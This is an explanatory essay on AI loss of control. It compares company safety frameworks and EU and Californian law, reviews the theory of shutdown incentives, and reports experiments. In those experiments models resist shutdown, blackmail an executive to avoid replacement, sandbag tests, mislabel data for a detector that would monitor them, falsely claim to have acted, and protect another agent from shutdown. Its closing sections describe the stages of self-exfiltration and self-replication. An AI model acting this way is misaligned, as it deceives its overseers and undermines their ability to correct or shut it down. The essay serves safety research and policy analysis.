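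One of the levels Google tracks is Stealth and Situational Awareness. Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness is the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting in which a model is running. A model reaches this level when it has enough of both abilities that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control", even if there is no evidence that the model has tried to do so.

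This level grew out of exploratory work. Google's previous approach centred on warning levels for when a model starts to reason deceptively. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), Flynn, King and Dragan described a broader concern with misaligned models that interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. They saw particular danger in models that are good at AI research, because developers are likely to use them to produce and deploy other models. The April version merged misalignment and AI research into one risk domain.

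The merger reflects Google's view that misalignment risks may begin at the tracked level, and its expectation that they will become severe at the Critical Capability Levels for AI research. But a model that is not very good at research could also do severe damage by hacking on its own initiative. Google's critical level for cyberattacks is about misuse, and the safeguards it describes there are aimed at people who abuse the model. OpenAI's approach seems safer on this point, since a High rating for cybersecurity also calls for safeguards against misalignment.

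Google defines two critical levels for AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level if Google has used it to speed up AI development and progress has substantially accelerated from historical rates as a result. It reaches the automation level if it can take over all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that is trying to make AI more capable, at roughly the same total cost. "Any team" could mean every team or just one. If it means every team, the automation level is close to Anthropic's test of replacing its whole research staff, with a stricter limit on cost. If automating one team is enough, Google's threshold is far lower.

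Google's acceleration level is a late signal because AI progress must already have sped up, whereas Anthropic also counts acceleration it expects. Google's alert threshold should make up for some of the delay.

Google can judge these levels from its own experience of using a model. It does not expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so that experience is good evidence of what the model can do. When it tests for misuse, by contrast, it has to assume that outsiders may work harder than its testers did to bring out a dangerous ability.

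Google recommends security for each level using a scale from the research organisation RAND. It recommends Security Level 3 for the acceleration level because it expects faster progress to come from models working within a company's systems, which would make stolen weights less useful on their own. It recommends Security Level 4 for the automation level because anyone with the weights and enough computing power, including another AI system, might quickly reach far more dangerous capabilities. Google notes that these protections also guard against a model exfiltrating itself. It allows itself to use weaker security in some cases, for example if its security matches what other developers apply to similar models.

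At either critical level, Google also requires a safety case, a reviewable argument that the risk is acceptable. Google must approve the safety case before releasing the model and before "high-risk internal deployments", such as using the model to automate AI research or build internal security systems. The requirement does not cover further development, so Google could keep training the model without an approved safety case. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is stricter on this point because a Critical rating halts development.

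At the tracked level for stealth, Google periodically reassesses the risk. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts). Google may instead accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make its abilities dangerous. That judgement relies heavily on tests of behaviour, even though the category exists because models at this level may be able to get around oversight.

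### Loss of control in European and Californian law

The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act both cover loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, list both among several recent legal texts that have drawn policymakers' attention to this risk. They also list the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal.

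Companies can sign the European Code, which dates from July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies must always assess four risks under that chapter: loss of control, harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They estimate how likely and severe each risk is and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and repeat the assessment until it is.

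The Code describes loss of control as the risk of people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists possible sources, including misalignment, deception, self-replication, self-improvement and resistance to having its goals changed. In Europe, companies should therefore still consider self-replication. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

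California enacted its law, also known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident of a certain size. The incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. It must also involve the model doing one of three things:

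- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A model that evades control meets the definition only if it poses a material risk of harm on that scale. The Act covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework that sets out their own capability thresholds and safeguards. They must also assess the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and send the state a summary, by default every three months.

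Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Act includes loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, but does not define loss of control. Theft or unauthorised modification of a model's weights also counts, but only if it causes death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, that counts even without an injury, provided the way it does so shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

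These conditions would make some escapes hard to classify. Suppose a model copies its weights to a rented server and the copy stays idle. Nobody is hurt, so neither the clause on weights nor the clause on loss of control applies. The developer's duty to report would depend on whether the model had deceived it along the way and whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If the weights were unguarded and the model copied them without deception, the developer might not have to report the escape, even though it could no longer switch off the copy.

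### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to meet both the European and Californian rules. Its definition of loss of control takes the inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" from the European text, and adds evading a developer's or user's controls and the list of crimes from the Californian one. Its list of sources of loss of control is shorter than the European one, including misalignment, deception and self-improvement but not self-replication.

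OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if, for example, a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage or losses from a single incident. California law also counts serious injuries towards the 50. Both figures are far below the level of harm that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls severe.

OpenAI divides the capabilities relevant to loss of control into three tiers:

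- **Tier 1:** The model reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but falls short of expert humans. It shows basic awareness of its situation when testers draw it out, and deceives only in narrow scenarios with heavy prompting. It might, for instance, do slightly worse on a test when told to.
- **Tier 2:** The model has about the same impact as an expert doing complex, sustained work. It can reliably evade detection by a variety of methods, including monitoring of its chain of thought. Examples include hiding flaws in software that survive expert review.
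- **Tier 3:** The model is better than the most expert humans at most complex projects and can work autonomously for long periods. It is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out an attempt to evade human control. It might also acquire resources and expand its capacity while people actively try to stop it.

That last example brings back much of what OpenAI had moved to a Research Category in 2025. It has less force here because OpenAI calls the tiers outside AI self-improvement "exploratory", warns that they may change substantially, and attaches no particular response to any of them. Its general rule is not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. The framework covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, internal models that might circumvent oversight.

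Each tier combines a model's capability with its ability to avoid detection, and the two need not improve together. One model might do research better than any human while writing out its reasoning openly. Another might be a mediocre engineer that is very good at recognizing tests and evading monitors. OpenAI does not explain which tier either would belong in. The second model is arguably more worrying, but it would stay in Tier 1 if a model must meet both parts of a tier's description to reach it. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, but that would help only if the threshold were clear.

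### The definitions side by side

| Body and category | Capability or behaviour | What triggers action | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Capability, together with access and reliance | Sabotage that raises the odds of global catastrophe becomes plausible | Reports on abilities, propensities, monitoring and overall risk |
| Anthropic: automated research | Capability, or the observed or expected pace of progress | Models could replace the whole research staff, or progress doubles largely because of automation | Stronger security, logging of AI development and outside review; delay in two competitive situations |
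| Google: stealth and situational awareness | Capability; evidence about behaviour can lower the assessed risk | Google cannot rule out that the model significantly undermines human control | Periodic risk assessments, and monitoring if needed |
| Google: AI research | Observed acceleration, or the capability to automate | Progress substantially accelerates, or a model can do the work of "any team" | Security Level 3 or 4; a safety case before release and high-risk internal use |
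| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*: loss of control | Capability, including the ability to deceive | Three tiers, exploratory outside self-improvement | No deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| EU Code of Practice: loss of control | A situation: people cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | The company judges the risk unacceptable | Safeguards and reassessment until the risk is acceptable |
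| California's Act: evading control | Behaviour, with a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | A material risk of such an incident; separately, a critical safety incident | A published framework that the company must follow; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |

### An ability or a situation

The deeper disagreement is over whether the danger lies in what a model can do or in the situation people are in. For example, a developer might give an ordinary model administrator rights over a training cluster. To finish a job sooner, the model switches off a monitoring process and changes some passwords, and the engineers need two days to get back in. The model is not capable enough at research to reach any of the research thresholds, and its actions are too clumsy to count as stealthy. But people could not reliably direct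 it or shut it down for those two days, which is what the European definition describes.

Google's automation level and Anthropic's research threshold can both be reached without anyone losing control of a model. For example, a model that could do the work of every AI researcher at Google for the same money would reach Google's level even if it stopped whenever someone told it to. A comparable model at Anthropic would reach that company's threshold.

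Developers have good reason to define abilities, because they can test for an ability before they release a model but may discover a loss of control only after it has happened. Precautions at the automation level make sense even for an obedient model, since someone could steal it and its successor might be less obedient. But a list of abilities can miss the first case, where the trouble came from access and careless supervision.

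The European approach comes closer to what people fear, but a company cannot measure a situation that has not yet arisen. It has to work out which abilities, propensities and kinds of access would lead to it. OpenAI's tiers are an attempt to do this, but they leave out access. Anthropic's threshold for high-stakes settings handles access better, because the same model can cross it when given a more sensitive job. But terms such as "highly relied on" and "moderate capacity" are vague, and Anthropic decides when they apply.

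Company and government definitions overlap. Google's acceleration level and Anthropic's test of doubled progress both describe the state of the whole field as much as the ability of a model. California's Act leaves large developers to define the capability thresholds in their own frameworks and does not prescribe how high they should be. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

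California's incident rules cover what a model has done, including deception that injured nobody, but the deception clause excludes behaviour during an evaluation designed to elicit it. Most of the published evidence that models resist shutdown comes from such evaluations.

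## Avoiding shutdown: the argument and the experiments

The idea that AI systems would resist shutdown began as an argument about goals, before any system was able to resist. Since 2025, researchers have tested it on language models, and several have tampered with shutdown mechanisms in experiments. It is much harder to establish whether they do so for the reason the argument gives.

### Why almost any goal could favour staying on

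*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play once it is turned off, so it would give a very low rating to any action that lets someone turn it off. A capable robot would therefore try to prevent shutdown, even though nobody had programmed it to value survival. Omohundro expected the same robot to copy itself onto other machines, acquire resources and protect its goal from changes, because all of these lead to more chess. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), he complained that "very smart people" still rejected the argument, though his nine-year-old nephew could follow it.

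The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term instrumental convergence for the general idea that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, because these help achieve almost any final goal.

Suppose a finished booking is worth 1 to the agent that books a family's weekend, and an unfinished one is worth 0. There is a 20% chance that the parent will shut the agent down before it finishes. The agent can prevent this, but the effort reduces the booking's value by 5%. Accepting the risk yields an expected value of 0.80, and resisting yields 0.95, so an agent that maximises expected value will resist. The calculation would be the same if the goal were chess or medical research.

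The calculation changes if resistance works only with probability q. The agent then gains 0.20 × q on average by resisting but still loses 0.05, so resisting is worthwhile only when q is above 0.25. An agent that expects the parent to notice and shut it down anyway does better to keep booking without resisting.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow builds a broader objection on this kind of point. Something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Most people could do more with a billion dollars, but few try to become billionaires, because it would take too much time and they would probably fail. Gallow asked which choices a perfectly rational agent would tend to make if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's current desires, and keep more choices open for later,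 but no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources.

By contrast, *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues that, when shutdown cuts off every other outcome, avoiding it is optimal on average for most reward functions. This conflicts with Gallow's result less than it seems to. In that case, keeping options open is nearly the same as staying on. Gallow's agent faces a wider range of decisions, and in many of them the two differ.

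Neither result is much direct evidence about a language model, because developers don't pick its goals at random. They train it to finish tasks, which shutdown would interrupt. They also train it to follow instructions, but the comparison between 0.95 and 0.80 gives obedience no value.

### Corrigibility and the price of shutting down

The obvious remedy is to make the agent value stopping when told to. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues tried to work out how to do this. They called a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite default incentives to resist. At a minimum, such a system tolerates attempts to change it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and preserves people's ability to correct it.

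They studied a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button, and set five requirements for its goal:

- The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent the press.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause someone else to.
- It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Meeting all of these with a reward for shutting down is surprisingly hard. If the booking agent receives a value s when it shuts down on request, accepting the 20% risk yields 0.80 + 0.20s. Resisting still yields 0.95, so the agent does better by resisting if s is below 0.75. If the reward is too large, the agent has a reason to cause its own shutdown, for example by booking something outrageous. If making sure the parent shuts it down reduces its payoff by 0.05, it gets s − 0.05, which is better than waiting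 once s is above about 1.06.

If the reward is between 0.75 and 1.06, the agent leaves the button alone. But if manipulating the parent lowers the agent's payoff by only 0.01, the safe range narrows to between 0.95 and about 1.01. Soares and colleagues proved general versions of both failures and noted that the reward must be set more precisely as the loss from manipulation shrinks. That loss presumably shrinks as systems become more capable.

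They then examined a technique from co-author Stuart Armstrong that adjusts the reward so that the agent always expects the same value whether or not someone presses the button. The agent then has no incentive to influence the press, but it also has no incentive to keep the button working. If it were writing software to run heavy machinery, it would leave out a stop function that took slightly more effort to include.

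The agent can also gain by arranging its own shutdown. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The agent could instead build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the unpressed case is worth 10, and the adjustment credits the agent with the same 10 when the arm presses the button. Its expected value doubles, although the odds of heads haven't changed. Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was still "wide-open".

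Their proofs assume an agent that maximises a function its designers wrote down. Developers instead train a language model on examples and rewards, and learn afterwards how it weighs stopping against finishing its task. The proofs therefore do not predict what any given model will do, but balancing the two is also difficult in practice, since a model that stops too readily lets anyone interrupt its work.

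### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for a reason an agent would prefer to keep its off switch. Their agent tries to maximise value for a person but is unsure what that person values. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait, which gives the person a chance to switch it off.

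Suppose an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the agent waits and the person always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only if it is good, which yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The agent gains 4 by leaving the switch alone, because the person's decision gives it information it lacks.

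But people make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability e in either case, waiting yields 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e. This falls to 2 when e reaches 0.4, and above that the agent does better by bypassing the person.

The break-even point depends on the agent's confidence. If the agent is 95% sure that the action is good, acting yields 9 and waiting yields 9.5 − 10e, where e is the person's error rate, so it defers only to someone who is wrong less than 5% of the time. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, the agent defers as long as the person is wrong less often than the agent expects to be wrong itself. A completely certain agent has no reason to defer to anyone who ever makes mistakes.

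Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not think this was always bad. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. They also found that designers cannot simply make an agent as uncertain as possible, because an underconfident agent is not very useful.

Soares and colleagues had already rejected uncertainty about goals as a sufficient answer. They gave the example of an agent built to maximise people's internal satisfaction that does not yet know what satisfies them. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and then resist attempts to stop it drugging people, because it has no doubts about the rule by which it learns what is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the agent is trying to maximise the right thing and treats a press of the off switch as evidence about it. They acknowledge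 another weakness, which is that the press is the only source of information in their model. An agent with other sources might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of belief and human error, and reduces the agent's choice to five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model people as imperfect reasoners and again find that the agent must be uncertain about what people value if it is to leave its off switch enabled. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to many steps, and the agent's incentive to defer comes from rewards it has learned instead of built-in uncertainty. This is closer to how developers train language models, which do not come with an explicit estimate of what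 their users value.

### Palisade's tests and DeepMind's reanalysis

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the best-known experiment in 2025. It placed a model in a closed command-line environment and gave it a few easy maths problems. Partway through, the model received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine. It could accept the shutdown and leave the problems unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown. Palisade counted interference as resistance.

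Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* lists OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 and xAI's Grok 4 among the leading models that sometimes interfered with shutdown. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced this behaviour in most models but did not end it, and Grok 4's interference rate rose from 93% to 97%. OpenAI's o4-mini resisted in 23.4% of runs although its system prompt, the standing instructions for a model, told it to allow shutdown even if its task was unfinished.

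A participant in a one-week research sprint at BlueDot, which supports newcomers to AI safety, repeated this last test in December 2025. In 100 runs, o4-mini resisted about 15% of the time. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 22%, which barely overlaps with Palisade's range.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* investigates why this happens. The company's interpretability team built a close copy of the environment and changed the instructions step by step, running Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition. Without advance notice of a shutdown, the model complied in 7% of runs. Compliance rose to 84% when the user's message said that a shutdown might come and that the model should allow it, and to 100% when the message added that this took priority over everything else.

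The 7% is the share of runs in which Gemini immediately asked for the next problem. DeepMind counted anything else as non-compliance, including saving results or submitting answers early, so the other 93% of runs were not necessarily sabotage. Palisade counted only successful interference.

Two other conditions tested self-preservation more directly. In one, DeepMind gave Gemini the clear instructions and told it that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. It still complied every time. In the other, DeepMind kept the original instructions but sent the shutdown request after the model had submitted its answers, and it again complied every time. A model protecting its own existence should have resisted even after finishing the maths. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini gave the same results in 500 runs each, and the BlueDot participant found no resistance from o4-mini in another 100 runs with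 DeepMind's wording.

DeepMind concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive did, and that the environment was too noisy to detect a mild preference for survival. This seems right about the drive, but most people would understand Palisade's instruction, which told the models to allow shutdown "even if you have not completed the task". When DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment, they worked less well than DeepMind's. If compliance depends this much on wording, an ordinary user cannot count on finding the right words. Even 1,000 runs without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of about 0.3%, which would matter for a model that runs millions of times a day.

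In the comments under DeepMind's post, a reader objected that the reanalysis had confirmed the theory it seemed to undermine. The reader argued that instrumental convergence never required a model to value survival for its own sake. A model that blocks shutdown to finish its maths is reasoning as Omohundro's chess robot would, and better instructions outweigh that reasoning only in this one case. One of the investigators replied by distinguishing narrow convergence, in which a model protects its current task, from general convergence, in which training has given it a tendency to preserve itself whatever the task. The experiments show only the narrow kind, which worried him much less because a user who sets the goal can also set limits that take precedence.

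The objector has the better reading of the original argument, which requires only a goal and a way to protect it. The investigator's distinction still matters for safety because a developer can fix two conflicting instructions in the prompt, but can't fix a goal it doesn't know the model has.

### Replacement, role-play and awareness of being tested

Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic ran a test in 2025 whose results are harder to explain as models trying to finish a task. Models worked as email agents for a fictional company and learned from messages that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Many tried to blackmail him. Most still did so at least sometimes when the researchers gave them no particular goal and described the replacement as having the same aims, leaving a model little to gain for its task by avoiding replacement.

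The motives in the models' written reasoning varied: some of it included doubt that the new system really had the same aims, some included an assumption that the models' removal must be bad for the company, and some included statements that self-preservation was important. Anthropic suspected a mixture of motives. Zhang and colleagues note that system-prompt rules against such behaviour reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it.

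The setting was contrived, and a model may have treated it as fiction and written the blackmail scene that the affair seemed to invite. But Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. This counts against the idea that models misbehave only because they recognize that the scenario is invented. The comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment because the runs were grouped by what the model wrote, and whatever led it to call the situation real may also have led it to blackmail.

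DeepMind found nearly the opposite pattern. In 89% of the runs where Gemini failed to comply despite advance notice, it reasoned about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Gemini treated the shutdown as a puzzle to solve. Suspecting a test can therefore lead a model to behave better in one setting and worse in another, so no simple correction for that suspicion will work in every setting.

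Explaining the behaviour as role-play is also less reassuring than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent playing a character with a survival instinct can do real harm if it has real tools.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They thought both relied too heavily on striking anecdotes, attributed human traits too readily and lacked a strong theory to test. This criticism applies more readily to blackmail by a fictional email agent than to DeepMind's reanalysis, because the reanalysis changed one condition at a time and counted what happened. Two studies from late 2026 do the same on a much larger scale.

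### Stop requests that an agent can check

An agent may have a good reason to ignore a message telling it to stop. Attackers hide instructions in web pages and files, and an agent should not obey them. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) separated this caution from resistance to shutdown by giving agents a tool to check whether a request carried the trusted operator's signature.

The researchers took recordings of agents at work and inserted a stop request partway through. The recordings came from two sets of benchmark tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. The researchers tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each source. Each model faced six versions of the request at each of ten points in every task or session, for a total of 63,000 tests.

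Most models nearly always stopped. The overall rate of non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three, while the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7% on Terminal-Bench.

Some agents checked the signature, learned that the request was genuine, and carried on anyway. These cases made up 60.8% of the non-compliance on SWE-chat, but less than 1% of all responses there. In one, Kimi K3 asked for a delay because its fix was complete but not yet submitted. In another test, which warned that the token budget was almost used up and ordered it to stop, Kimi wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of the recordings to 1.2% near the end, partly because more agents wrote that they had almost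 finished. This fits the task-completion reading well.

On SWE-chat, 18.5% of the non-compliant responses contained an agreement to stop but used the command for postponing, which looks more like a mistake than resistance.

The signature check made a large difference. Biyani and colleagues had also run the two benchmarks without it, and had planted a fake order to stop inside files and query results that the agents read. The results for Terminal-Bench show how hard it is to get both cases right:

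| Model | Ignored a genuine request, with signature check | Ignored a genuine request, without it | Obeyed a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

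When models had no way to check whether a request was genuine, those that obeyed genuine requests tended to obey forged ones too. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine requests when it couldn't check them and none when it could, so testing it only without the check would have made it look far more resistant than it is.

Biyani and colleagues also asked two other models to judge the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The benchmark tests scored 0.95 or higher. The SWE-chat tests scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use. Resistance persisted in these more realistic sessions, so it is probably not just a reaction to obvious tests. But the models under test may detect clues that the judges did not.

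### Whom the behaviour protects

In the scenarios of Zhang and colleagues, a simulated person gives the agent a decision about itself instead of a direct order, which would leave it little to decide. For example, a hospital pharmacy agent has to report faults in its own dose checks, knowing that the report will get it deactivated. They ran 15 models through 142 such scenarios. Judge models rated the behaviour, and fixed rules were used to check the record of tool use for the necessary step.

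The agents showed what the study calls self-preservation in 26.4% of nearly 7,000 runs, and in 70% of those cases the outcome the person needed never happened. The definition is broad enough to include an agent that hesitates and then complies, or one that hands the decision back to the person. Claude Haiku 5.5 has one of the highest rates, at 61%, but in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back, which many users would consider appropriate.

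Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate, 64%, and it more often acted covertly or intervened directly. It ignored only about 1% of verifiable stop requests in the tests by Biyani and colleagues. The studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but a model that obeys orders to stop can evidently still be unreliable when the choice is left to it.

Matched pairs of scenarios come closest to separating the rival explanations. The agent faces the same decision in both scenarios, and the only difference is who loses by it. If the agent is just finishing its task, playing a role or reacting to an obvious test, changing who loses should make little difference to what it decides.

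The agent's own stake in the outcome made a clear difference in two of the pairs. In one, agents labelled transcripts to train a deception detector. They mislabelled deceptive transcripts in 21% of runs when the detector would monitor the agent itself, and in 7% when it would monitor another agent or a human employee. In the other, agents deliberately gave wrong answers on a knowledge test in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when the score had no such consequence.

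In other pairs, the agent's behaviour had little to do with its own survival. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of runs, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents obstructed a cost cut in 64% of runs when it would remove an ordinary software tool, and in 51% when it would remove the agent itself.

Zhang and colleagues also changed one pressure at a time in 12 of the scenarios. When the agent faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, the share of runs in which it blocked the outcome fell from 24% to 12%. Cases in which agents mentioned their own fate fell from 10% of runs to 3%, while cases in which they mentioned the task stayed at 12%. When the work was less likely to fail without the agent, cases that mentioned the task fell by about half, and those that mentioned the agent's fate did not change.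 Stated reasons are poor evidence of what drives a model, but here they changed with the circumstances they referred to, so both explanations seem to be true of different cases.

This seems to conflict with DeepMind's finding that the threat of deletion had no effect. The most likely explanation is that DeepMind had clearly told its models what took priority, so they had no open choice for the threat to influence. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

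Awareness of the test does not explain much of the result. The researchers saved the reasoning of three models, and two of them described almost every run as a test but still showed the behaviour. Telling agents that they were in an evaluation lowered the rate only from 68% to 60%. Role-play is harder to rule out. Qwen3.8-27B kept referring to its assigned goal and planning to hide its actions, which Zhang and colleagues thought might reflect how it understood its role.

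The agents' statements were a poor guide to their actions. In 35% of the cases of self-preservation, the agent promised to take the necessary step but never did, and in another 9% it falsely claimed to have taken it. In these cases, the agent would have seemed cooperative to anyone who read only the conversation. Records of tool use can also mislead, since an agent may file the report it was asked for but leave out the important part.

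### Protecting other models

Self-interest does not easily explain why a model would protect another model. Fortune (2026) reports that in experiments at the University of California, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for another AI agent with which it had a history of good interactions. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, said that their prompts had not stressed the importance of completing a task.

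A Google DeepMind team had found that scheming and sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing without goal-stressing language, which businesses hardly ever use in their prompts. If Song is right about her prompts, such language cannot explain her results. Fortune (2026) later reported the researchers' possible explanations, which include patterns of loyalty learned from human writing and "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". Neither depends on instrumental convergence. For example, a model that imitates human loyalty could obstruct a shutdown even if doing so did not help it complete its own task.

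### Goals that come from training

Nearly all these experiments give the model its goal in the prompt. A goal that the model acquired in training is more worrying, because nobody knows it is there to write an instruction that overrides it.

Training can make a model argue against its own shutdown. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on short exchanges that treat continued operation as worth preserving. The models then argued against shutdown in conversations of up to eight turns, citing losses such as accumulated context and unfinished work. In one conversation, a university help-desk assistant facing an account migration scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation because it argued strongly for its own continuation but did not refuse or deceive anyone. The researchers trained in this tendency deliberately, so the result does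 not show that ordinary training creates it.

Biyani and colleagues suggest running their tests on models trained to have misaligned goals. They also point out that their method measures only what an agent does after a stop request arrives. An agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would score as fully compliant, and an agent that had already copied itself to another machine could obey the request while the copy survived.

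## Surviving and copying itself outside the developer's control

Switching off a model stops it only on the machines its developer controls. If a working copy is running somewhere else, someone has to find it before it can be shut down, and by then it may have made more copies. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines a full replica as the model's weights, the application code around it and the software environment it runs in.

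### Five stages of ordinary work

To replicate, a system has to obtain its weights, obtain computing power, run a copy, pay for it and survive attempts to remove it.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so the first stage is trivial there. A closed model, whose weights exist only on its developer's servers, would have to self-exfiltrate. That takes a system administrator's knowledge of how to find and move large files, and probably a hacker's skill at getting past access controls. The size of the weights is also an obstacle. In the experiments in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a model with 122 billion parameters took up about 119 gigabytes. Some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026).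 At the same ratio, their weights would fill about 5 terabytes, and a developer that monitors its outgoing traffic has a fair chance of noticing a transfer of that size.

A system can rent computing power if it can fill in forms and pay, though an identity check is the likely obstacle. It can also steal computing power if it has the hacking skill, but this fails if the machines are well defended or lack suitable processors. The 122-billion-parameter model ran on two processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A 5-terabyte model would need more than 60 such processors just to hold its weights, which rules out most places where it could run undetected.

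Running the copy is routine technical work. The agent installs software, loads the weights and checks that the copy responds. This goes wrong when the hardware is unfamiliar or when the agent loses track of a long job.

To cover its costs, a copy must be able to earn money through paid work or fraud, and it needs somewhere to keep that money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) notes that users already experiment with agents for trading and freelance work, and argues that agents able to fund their own operation are a near-term possibility. But an agent avoids much of the difficulty when a person lends it a bank account. Without that help, a copy could fail because a marketplace closes its account or because it earns less than its servers cost.

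To keep running, an AI system must maintain itself carefully, for example by keeping backups and moving before an account expires. A suspicious cloud provider or a security team can shut down a copy, or the copy can fail through its own mistakes. Identical copies share weaknesses, so whatever exposes one may help defenders find the rest.

An agent with an 80% chance of success at each of the five stages has only a 33% chance of getting through all of them on its first attempt. But it can often try again, so the best points to stop it are those where one failure is final, such as when a developer catches a model moving its own weights and shuts it down.

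### When a population grows

Suppose each copy earns $50 a day after paying for its server, and starting another copy costs $1,000. If the copies pool their money, 100 of them can start five more each day. The population therefore grows only if defenders remove fewer than about 5% of the copies each day.

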